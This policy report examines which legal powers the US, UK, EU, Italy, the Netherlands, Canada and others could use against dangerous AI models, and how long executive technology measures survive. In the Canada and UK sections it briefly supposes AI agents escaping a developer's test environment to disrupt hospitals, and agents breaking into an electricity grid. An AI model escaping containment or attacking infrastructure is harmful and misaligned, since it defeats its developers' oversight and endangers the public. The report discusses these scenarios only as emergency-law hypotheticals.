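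The emergency condition might not constrain the president much. He decides when to declare an emergency, and Congress can rarely end one. He could also cite the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks to justify rationing chips to slow the spread of AI hacking tools. A time limit in the same text looks more useful. It would limit controls on civilian distribution to a year, plus up to 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential.

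Other changes to Title I would limit the government's power in one way and strengthen it in others. A priority order would have to be "necessary" to promote the national defence, rather than "necessary or appropriate" as under current law. The maximum fine for disobeying would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Officials could also waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If AI models counted as critical technologies, this could weaken the regulation that lets a company refuse an order for something it does not sell. That regulation gave Anthropic one of its better defences in February.

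The bill would leave the information power mostly as it is. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand to $100,000, still a trivial sum for a frontier developer. It would also forbid officials from using the power to collect sensitive personal information. The Research Service describes no limit on how often officials can demand reports and no special rule for AI. A new subcommittee would study emerging technologies, including AI, but only for their effects on defence.

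Large purchases and subsidies now need an act of Congress, but the president can waive that rule, and Congress seldom gets to vote. The committee's bill would drop both the rule and the waiver power, and would instead require officials to notify Congress of projects above $100 million.

### Questions about the June letter

Four members of Congress responded within a week to Commerce's letter to Anthropic, sending Commerce Secretary Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked what facts were behind the finding of a military intelligence risk and whether other public models had the same ability. They also asked whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, what would have to change before Commerce lifted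 the controls, and who would decide.

These were good questions, but ordinary members cannot compel an answer. The members asked for one by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Anthropic was also negotiating with officials and improving its safeguards at the time, so there is little basis for crediting the members' letter with this change.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, at a budget hearing in July, and he defended sending the letter without an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement, so the letter gets less review across government than an application does.

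S&P Global (2026) reports several other exchanges from the hearing. Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Kessler said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

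Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order, which describes a voluntary framework. His remark is the clearest public evidence that officials saw export controls as a way to enforce that framework, and a developer that later claimed coercion would quote him.

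Congress controls the agency's budget, which should give the agency some reason to answer such questions. Kessler was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. But refusing the increase would mainly hurt the agents who look for smuggled chips, because a letter to one company costs almost nothing to send. A more precise tool is ECRA, the export control statute, which entitles committees with jurisdiction to see the department's licensing information when their chair or senior minority member asks.

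### The Remote Access Security Act

The House had already voted to give Commerce the power it arguably lacked in June. It passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans voting against, according to *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August.

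The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers, alongside exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both deliberate and negligent access, but the bill does not lower the standard for criminal guilt.

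Members were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips, but the term "item" also includes software and technology. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce could have regulated access to Fable directly, without arguing that giving users Fable's answers amounted to giving them the model. It would still have had to show that a hosted model was an item under the Act and explain why every foreigner posed a serious risk.

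The bill's safeguards are weaker than the power it grants. Commerce would have to keep two committees informed of planned regulations, including the risk each one addresses and its likely effect on the economy, but the bill states that Commerce does not need their approval. The duty to inform applies to "regulations", so a private letter to one company might not trigger it. If senators take up the bill, they could easily address Meeks's complaint by extending the duty to individual letters.

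A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, is much milder. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June, and it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

### Does executive action bring legislation closer?

Officials sometimes defend using an old power as a temporary measure until Congress acts. Critics worry that this removes the pressure on Congress to act. The record on AI and similar cases is short and doesn't fully support either side.

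There is little evidence that executive action speeds up Congress. The best example of it doing so is TikTok, where Congress passed a statute after courts had blocked the president's orders, but that took more than three years. The June letter caused alarm in both parties but led to no law on when the government may stop a model. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House before the letter, and there is no sign that the letter helped it advance in the Senate.

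The case that executive action causes delay is more plausible, though hard to prove. In November, Commerce issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The rule dealt with much of what had worried the House, so senators now have less reason to spend time on the bill. But the bill had already been waiting ten months. The rule also covers chips rather than models, and lawyers have questioned parts of it, which gives Commerce a reason to want a statute. The administration's attitude may matter more. Kessler said at the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and a president who can stop a model by letter gains little from a law that would set standards and deadlines for doing so.

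Executive action has most clearly influenced the text of legislation. California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same threshold and wording as Biden's order, which Trump had rescinded months earlier. Congress also drafts bills in response to what presidents do. After the Pentagon used the DPA to buy shares in the mining company MP Materials, the committee's rewrite of the Act capped such government holdings below 15% of a company.

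Biden's order and the rule proposed under it had definitions, thresholds and reporting dates that legislators could adopt or dispute when drafting a bill. The June letter set no standards, so a senator who wanted to turn it into law would have to start almost from scratch.

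## Emergency and security powers outside the United States

Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government can give them orders directly. Governments outside the United States and China mostly deal with models that foreign companies train and run abroad. These governments also have older statutes they could use at short notice.

| Power | Trigger | Object | What officials can require | Penalty |
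|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that has happened or is about to | Almost anything in the UK | Almost any proportionate measure, for up to 30 days at a time | Up to three months in prison |
| UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A security risk from someone gaining control | Companies and assets, including AI | Conditions on a deal, or its reversal | Up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is more |
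| Article 122 of the EU's main treaty | Economic difficulties, especially shortages | Whatever the measure covers | Whatever the measure provides | Set in the measure |
| EU internal market emergency regulation, 2024 | A crisis that disrupts trade within the EU | Goods and services needed in the crisis | Mainly information and priority for orders | None for declining a priority request |
| EU export rules on unlisted items | Public security or human rights | Goods, software and technology leaving the EU | An export licence | Set by each country |
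| EU data protection law | Unlawful use of personal data | Companies handling the data of people in the EU | A limit or ban on processing | Up to 4% of worldwide revenue |
| Canada's Emergencies Act 1988 | A national emergency, believed on reasonable grounds | People and property in Canada | Depends on the type of emergency | Up to five years in prison and C$5,000 |

### United Kingdom

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* grants the broadest of these powers. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food or energy. AI agents that broke into the electricity grid could easily cause such an emergency, and ministers could act before the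 electricity supply was disrupted.

Emergency regulations can authorise the confiscation of property and prohibit specified activities. Ministers could therefore order a British data centre to stop running a model, or make telecoms companies block a foreign one. Ministers must declare that the regulations are proportionate to the danger and compatible with human rights, and they must believe that ordinary law would be too slow or too weak.

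Under section 27 of the Act, the regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Approved regulations can last up to 30 days, and ministers can renew them, according to the Scottish Government. Unlike an American president, a British government needs a majority to keep its emergency measures in force. The 30-day limit suits an attack in progress better than an AI model that stays dangerous. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

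The National Security and Investment Act has no such time limit, but it applies only to acquisitions. Mills & Reeve's *Changes to the scope of corporate transactions* (2026) explains that the Act covers risks from gaining control of companies or assets, and counts 17 sensitive sectors. Buyers must notify the government before taking a large enough stake in a company in one of these sectors, which include AI. In March 2026 the government decided to narrow the AI category to exclude off-the-shelf systems for standard business tasks, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Dechert adds that the Act has some reach outside the UK.

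Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, assets include software and know-how, and a licence can count as an acquisition. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. They could probably also stop a British developer from licensing its model weights to a foreign buyer. A developer that trains and releases its own model is much harder to stop under the Act. A lawyer might argue that publishing weights gives everyone who downloads them a right to use an asset, but that would be a strange use of a law about investments.

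### European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers over these models until August 2026. Officials would have needed another law to act against a model before that date, and they would still need one for a model that nobody had put on the EU market.

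Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the Council, which represents national governments, adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies run short. The Commission proposes a measure, a qualified majority of governments approves it, and the European Parliament has no vote. In 2022 the Council took 22 days to approve a cap on electricity producers' revenues and a levy on fossil fuel companies. Parliament sued in 2025 after governments used the article to set up a €150 billion fund for defence loans.

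The Council could probably use Article 122 to share out scarce computing power, or to help countries recover from an AI-assisted attack on their power supply. A ban on a model that had not yet caused harm would be hard to justify as a response to the economic situation.

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) is even less suitable for stopping a model. The EU adopted it after member countries closed borders and held back supplies from one another during the pandemic. EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures* summarises its purposes as protecting free movement, keeping critical goods and services available, and preventing new barriers within the EU. In an emergency, the Commission could ask companies to provide information or to fill orders for essential supplies first. The regulation might help hospitals get replacement computers after a cyberattack,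 but it would be more likely to hinder than help a country that wanted to keep a model out.

Export law gives national governments a more direct power. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items (civilian items with military uses) lets a country require export licences for items that are not on the common EU list. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control some of ASML's chipmaking machines. France could use it to require a licence before the French developer Mistral sent unpublished weights outside the EU. The EU definition of an export includes making software available electronically to someone abroad. This seems broader than the American definition, but it is unclear whether answering a prompt would count. A licence requirement would not restrict use of the model inside the EU.

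### How Italy restricted ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The fastest European action against AI companies relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which regulators can enforce without an emergency. Article 58 lets a national regulator limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, including any that users type into a chatbot.

| Order | Legal basis | Time to take effect | Response | Outcome |
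|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | GDPR, temporary limit | On receipt | OpenAI blocked Italian users and negotiated | Service returned after 29 days, with changes |
| DeepSeek, 30 January 2025 | GDPR, definitive limit | At once, two days after the first questions | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied | Restriction and an investigation |
| Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Dutch Goods Availability Act | Same day | China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites | Minister suspended the order after 50 days |

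The president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the ChatGPT order alone as a matter of urgency, and the board ratified it nine days later. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante's objections included the lack of age checks and inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's answers. WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply or risk a fine of up to 4% of its global revenue. OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy, though it said it believed it complied with privacy law.

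OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the regulator set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), seven of them due by the end of the month. The company had to explain how it used people's data in training, let them object, and give them a way to correct or erase false information. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to ask Italian users their age. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model or test it for dangerous abilities.

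ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe. Italy's regulator therefore changed an American product for many more people than those in its jurisdiction.

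The Garante's ordinary procedure achieved less than its urgent order, which had changed ChatGPT within a month. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run a public information campaign, which was one of the nine conditions. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, so the formal case took three years and left OpenAI with nothing to pay. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, and PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes the ruling as almost entirely about a single procedural point. The judgment did not concern the 2023 restriction.

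DeepSeek was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer what data it collected and gave it 20 days to answer. The company replied within two days that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply entirely unsatisfactory and restricted the service the same day. The app was no longer available in Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still use the website. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* gives this continued access as the reason EU law applied. The Garante also found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English.

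The order limits what DeepSeek does with Italian users' data, so it does not cover copies of the model that Italian companies run on their own servers. Privacy law is also an unreliable safety tool, because the Garante would have no grounds to act against a model that could help someone attack a hospital if its developer handled personal data properly.

### The Dutch order against Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since it came into force in 1952.

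Karremans, the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act that prohibited changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). He could block or reverse company decisions, but ordinary production could continue. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) cites serious governance failures and a risk that Europe would lose important technology. Karremans kept the order private until 12 October. Nexperia could challenge it in court, but a challenge would not suspend it (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia*, 2025). In separate proceedings that Nexperia's own directors had started, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive.

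China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November after talks with Beijing, and praised its measures to restore the supply of chips. Nexperia still has to tell the minister when it moves production resources or knowledge between its sites, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

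The order took effect quickly and probably made it harder to move technology out of the country, but it also contributed to the kind of shortage the Act is supposed to prevent. A Dutch minister might use the Act to stop a foreign owner from stripping a local AI company of its staff and equipment. It would be a poor basis for taking a dangerous model off the market, because its purpose is to keep goods available.

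### Canada's test of what counts as an emergency

Canada has the most detailed recent case law on whether a government may declare an emergency. Its *Emergencies Act* (1988) requires an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other federal law can deal with effectively. The situation must also seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale the provinces cannot handle, or threaten the country's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity.

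Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, against protesters whose trucks had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It declared a public order emergency, banned some assemblies and made banks freeze about 257 accounts. It ended the emergency nine days later. An inquiry required by the Act found in 2023 that the government had met the legal test. A federal judge disagreed in January 2024, and an appeals court unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026.

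A public order emergency must arise from "threats to the security of Canada". The definition of that phrase comes from the law on Canada's intelligence service, and the relevant part requires serious violence, or the threat of it, against people or property. The Federal Court of Appeal held that serious violence against people means at least bodily harm, and that purely economic damage does not count as violence against property. The intelligence service had found no such threat. Officials asked for another assessment, but the government declared the emergency before anyone had written it. The final advice to the prime minister included the caveat that its legal conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

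This legal test would be awkward to apply to an AI emergency. The government argued that making critical infrastructure unusable is as dangerous as damaging it. The court rejected that argument, partly because it would have covered peaceful blockades of pipelines and railways. Malicious software that locks a bank's computers might not meet the test either, because it makes them unusable without damaging them. An attack that destroyed equipment and cut off heating in winter would fit much better. It would be risky for a government to rely only on a prediction based on an AI system's test results, because the court wanted "compelling and credible information" and criticised the government's speculative language.

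The Act's other route, declaring a public welfare emergency, may suit AI better. Such an emergency can arise from a real or imminent "accident" that may endanger life or property or interrupt essential services, and it does not require violence. AI agents that escaped from a developer's test environment and disrupted hospitals could arguably qualify. The government could then take over property or direct people to provide essential services for up to 90 days at a time. Deliberate criminal use of a model would be harder to describe as an accident.

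The Canadian courts also heard the case after the emergency ended. The trial judge accepted that his ruling would have no practical effect on the measures but thought future governments needed guidance. Legion LegalTech's suit over Anthropic's models produced no such guidance.

The government says the rulings were made with hindsight and that such strict review "neuters the Act", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The trial judge gave the government some support, writing that he might have agreed with the decision had he been at the cabinet table. But the appeals court was applying limits that Parliament wrote into the Act to prevent a repeat of abuses under the War Measures Act. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case, with written arguments scheduled until May 2027.

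### India and South Korea

India has used a security power against foreign apps with far less difficulty than the United States. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash with Chinese troops, it blocked TikTok, WeChat and 57 other Chinese apps under section 69A of its Information Technology Act. That section lets officials block online content for reasons that include national security, and in urgent cases they can do so before giving the company a hearing. App stores removed TikTok within about a day, and the government made the ban permanent in January 2021. Officials could use the same section against a foreign chatbot.

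South Korea used a milder measure to get DeepSeek to make changes. On the recommendation of the country's privacy regulator, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025, but existing users could keep using it. DeepSeek acknowledged paying too little attention to Korean law and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, on 28 April. The regulator had found that the company was sending users' data abroad without their consent.

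### Blocking a foreign model and changing it

Most of these governments can stop a foreign company from serving people in their country. They can order local internet providers, app stores and data centres to cut off a service, or forbid the company to process local users' data. They generally cannot make the company retrain its model, protect its weights or stop a training run abroad. The Garante did order OpenAI to make changes, but its main leverage was that OpenAI wanted to return to Italy.

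That leverage depends on how much the company values the market. Losing the whole EU would hurt a developer far more than losing Italy, so the AI Act probably gives the Commission more leverage than any national regulator has. Blocking a useful model also harms the country's own businesses, as happened when customers lost access to Fable in June 2026.

The limit is less strict for countries that have their own developers. Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris, so British and French officials could give orders to staff and seize equipment if a statute allowed it. Other governments have nothing to block when an American developer keeps a dangerous model on its own servers and offers it to nobody abroad, even if the model could be used to attack their power grids.

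## How long technology rules made by the executive alone survive

On his first day back in office, President Trump ended the reporting duty that President Biden had placed on AI developers. He has kept the controls on chip exports to China that Biden introduced in 2022. Neither measure needed a new law, so Trump could have cancelled both. A single reversal rate would hide this difference, and it would also mix together several outcomes:

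- Reversal: a later administration cancels the measure.
- Amendment: officials change part of the measure and leave the rest in force.
- Lapse: the measure reaches its expiry date and nobody renews it.
- Court defeat: judges block the measure or strike it down.
- Withdrawal: the administration that issued the measure takes it back, as Commerce did with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.
- Codification: Congress writes the measure into a statute, so a later president cannot cancel it alone.

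### How often presidents revoke executive orders

In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee counted 4,244 executive orders issued by presidents from Harry Truman to Barack Obama. Later presidents had reversed 508 of them, about 12%. A change of party made little difference to the average number of reversals per year, perhaps because most orders are routine.

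*Between Two Fires*, a study of 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013, gives a much higher figure. Presidents revoked 33% of these orders and substantively amended 11%. The study leaves out ceremonial orders and counts revocations by any president, including the one who signed the order. It also classifies orders that presidents had "superseded", a word they use loosely. Of these supersessions, 39% changed nothing of substance, and the rest were split fairly evenly between what were in effect revocations and amendments.

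The average order in that study had a 1.1% chance of being revoked in any given year. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the president faced a Congress controlled by the other party, and 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of him rather than 28%. Presidents were most likely to revoke orders whose politics differed most from their own.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, found that presidents less often revoke orders that concern foreign policy or rest on a statute. *Between Two Fires* reports the same pattern, but also found that presidents amend such orders more often. The result on statutes probably doesn't apply to most measures based on existing powers, because the later study counts only statutes passed within the year before the order. The Defense Production Act, for example, dates from 1950.

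These averages may also be out of date. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. By January 2026, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### How Congress helps a new president cancel rules

An agency rule usually takes longer to cancel than an executive order, because the agency has to write another rule. But the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule quickly, by a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Rules from roughly the last 60 legislative days of a session can be challenged again in the next one, so a new president's party can cancel rules his predecessor issued near the end of his term. Once a rule is cancelled this way, the agency may not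 issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act once in 2001, 16 times in Trump's first term, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Those 42 resolutions are a tiny share of the more than 91,000 rules submitted since 1996, as counted by Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group. But most of those rules never faced a hostile new Congress within the time limit, so the share is a poor guide to whether a rule issued just before a change of party will survive.

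None of the 22 resolutions that overturned rules under the Congressional Review Act in 2025 concerned AI or chips. Congress left the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips, to the Commerce Department. A future president could therefore issue a similar rule, because the Act bans reissuing only rules that Congress has overturned.

A year after Commerce said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. That reasoning would not apply to the letter to Anthropic, because the Congressional Review Act exempts rules that apply only to a named company.

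### Net neutrality since 2005

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some of it or selling priority. Congress has never settled whether providers must follow it, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency whose majority usually belongs to the president's party, has had to rely on the Communications Act. The FCC can regulate broadband strictly if it counts as a "telecommunications service" under that act, but mostly cannot if it counts as an "information service".

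The FCC adopted voluntary net neutrality guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008, but its order did not survive, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. The agency adopted binding rules in 2015 under Obama and voted to repeal them in 2017 under Trump. The repeal took effect in June 2018, almost 17 months after Trump took office.

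Biden asked the FCC to restore the net neutrality rules in 2021. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality* reports that the commission lacked the votes until the Senate confirmed a new member in September 2023. The commission issued new rules in April 2024, but an appeals court suspended them before they took effect and struck them down on 2 January 2025. The court held that broadband is an information service. Judges no longer had to defer to the agency's reading of the law, so the court said it could "end the FCC's vacillations".

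That ruling is harder to undo than a repeal. A new president can reissue an order that his predecessor revoked, but the FCC cannot return to its 2015 reading unless Congress or a court changes the law. Similarly, if an appeals court ruled that an AI system's answer to a foreign user's prompt is not an export, the decision would probably outlast several administrations.

The substance of the 2015 rules has partly survived in state law. Perkins Coie notes that California and some other states have laws that largely mirror them.

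### Fourteen technology measures

The table covers significant federal measures on AI, advanced chips, internet access and foreign technology that a president or agency issued under existing law between January 2015 and June 2026. Which measures are significant is a matter of judgement. Closely related orders count as one measure. A measure's duration, in days, runs from the day it was issued if it is an executive order or memorandum, and from the day it took effect otherwise. For measures still in force, the duration runs to 1 December 2026.

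| Measure | Start | End | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality rules | 12 June 2015 | 11 June 2018 | 1,095 | Reversed |
| Order 13859, on AI research and standards | 11 February 2019 | In force | 2,850 | Kept |
| Order 13873, on foreign technology | 15 May 2019 | In force | 2,757 | Kept and renewed yearly |
| TikTok and WeChat orders | 6 August 2020 | 9 June 2021 | 307 | Blocked by courts, then reversed |
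| Chip export controls | 7 October 2022 | In force | 1,516 | Amended |
| Order 14105, on investment in Chinese technology | 9 August 2023 | In force | 1,210 | Codified |
| Order 14110, on AI | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 448 | Reversed |
| Memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 371 | Replaced |
| Second net neutrality rules | Never took effect | 2 January 2025 | 0 | Court defeat |
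| Ban on Kaspersky software | 20 July 2024 | In force | 864 | Kept |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 675 | Unenforced after 120 days, then reversed |
| Order 14141, on AI data centres | 14 January 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 190 | Reversed |
| Connected-vehicle rule | 17 March 2025 | In force | 624 | Kept |
| Export letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 | Withdrawn |

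Twelve of these measures passed to a new president from the other party, and six survived, meaning he left them in force with or without amendments. The connected-vehicle rule is one of the six because Biden's officials issued it and Trump let it take effect.

Order 14105 is the only one that Congress has codified. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on certain advanced technologies, including AI. The COINS Act of December 2025 largely adopted and expanded the programme, and the existing rules stay in force until the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by 13 March 2027 (Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*). The act also authorises $150 million a year for two years (Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations*, 2026).

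The median life is harder to calculate because six measures have not ended. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle unfinished lifespans, counts each of them only up to its present age. It gives a median of 675 days, or about 22 months. The Diffusion Rule officially lasted the same length of time, but companies never had to obey most of it.

Both results change with the selection rule:

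| Rule | Survived a change of party | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 measures | 6 of 12 | 675 days |
| Kaspersky ban and vehicle rule counted as part of order 13873, which they carry out | 4 of 10 | 448 days |
| Only measures that restrict companies or make them report | 5 of 9 | 1,095 days |
| All 14, but only the days when someone had to obey | 6 of 12 | 371 days |

Adding routine measures to the list would change the share that survived again. Commerce removed only one company from the Entity List between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). If each listing counted as a separate measure, nearly all would have survived.

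The sample is too small for a precise survival rate. Even in a random sample, six survivors out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. This sample is not random because it favors famous measures, which tend to be controversial. Eight of the 12 also went through the January 2025 handover to Trump, who revoked far more orders than usual. The table is therefore better evidence about his second term than about presidents in general.

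### Do security measures aimed abroad last longer?

In this sample, five of the seven security measures aimed at foreign countries or companies survived a change of party, compared with one of the five domestic measures. With numbers this small, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, but the result fits the finding that presidents revoke fewer foreign policy orders and amend more of them. Under the chip controls, for example, Commerce eased its review of some licences in January 2026 but kept the licence requirement.

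The rules that survived may have done so because they mostly restrict dealings with China or Russia, on which the parties largely agree. Of the two failures, the TikTok and WeChat orders would have cut Americans off from apps they used every day, and the Diffusion Rule limited sales to friendly countries.

The Commerce Department published the Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, and a rule on how chip factories check their customers the next day. It issued both under the same statute, just before the change of administration. The second rule was still in effect in mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier report, and in November Commerce tightened it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Export law did not protect the Diffusion Rule or Biden's restrictions on civilian firearm exports, most of which Commerce rescinded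 in September 2025.

Security measures can also end while the same party holds the presidency. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, but it suspended the extension within two months, during trade talks with China.

### Do measures last once companies have paid to comply?

A company that has already paid to comply with a rule may stop fighting it, or even defend it against cheaper competitors. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to argue that a president acting alone can produce lasting change by shifting the balance of power among interest groups. There is some broader evidence that policies are more likely to survive once they have had concrete effects. Between 1937 and early 2021, presidents revoked about 21% of orders that moved or committed government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders.

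The technology measures don't show this pattern. Nine of those that faced a change of party were aimed at companies. Companies had been complying with four of the nine for months by the handover: the 2015 net neutrality rules, the chip controls, the AI reporting duty and the Kaspersky ban. Two of these four survived, as did three of the five that had cost companies little or nothing by then, including the investment restrictions, which had applied for only 18 days.

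These cases are a weak test of whether compliance spending helps a rule survive, because the costs varied so much. Reporting to Commerce cost a developer very little, so ending the requirement wasted almost no investment. Companies also invest more readily in complying with rules they expect to last, so even a strong correlation between spending and survival would not prove that the spending kept the rules in place.

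High costs can also make a rule less likely to survive if companies anticipate them. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Companies had four months before most of the rule's requirements applied, which gave opponents enough time to lobby a new administration.

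## Whether short timelines justify relying on existing powers

Old statutes cover few of the tasks that AI oversight needs, and measures based on them often end early. The main argument for using them anyway is that powerful AI may arrive before Congress acts. It has five premises:

1. Dangerous or transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Adequate legislation will not arrive first.
3. An existing power can perform a task that lowers the risk.
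4. The measure will hold long enough to matter.
5. Its costs are smaller than the risk it removes.

The last three depend on the particular measure, so the argument can succeed for one order and fail for another.

### How soon dangerous AI might arrive

The case for short timelines became much stronger in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

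METR also measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks took human testers. Its original chart showed this length doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

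The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's study was under 4% in their most aggressive model.

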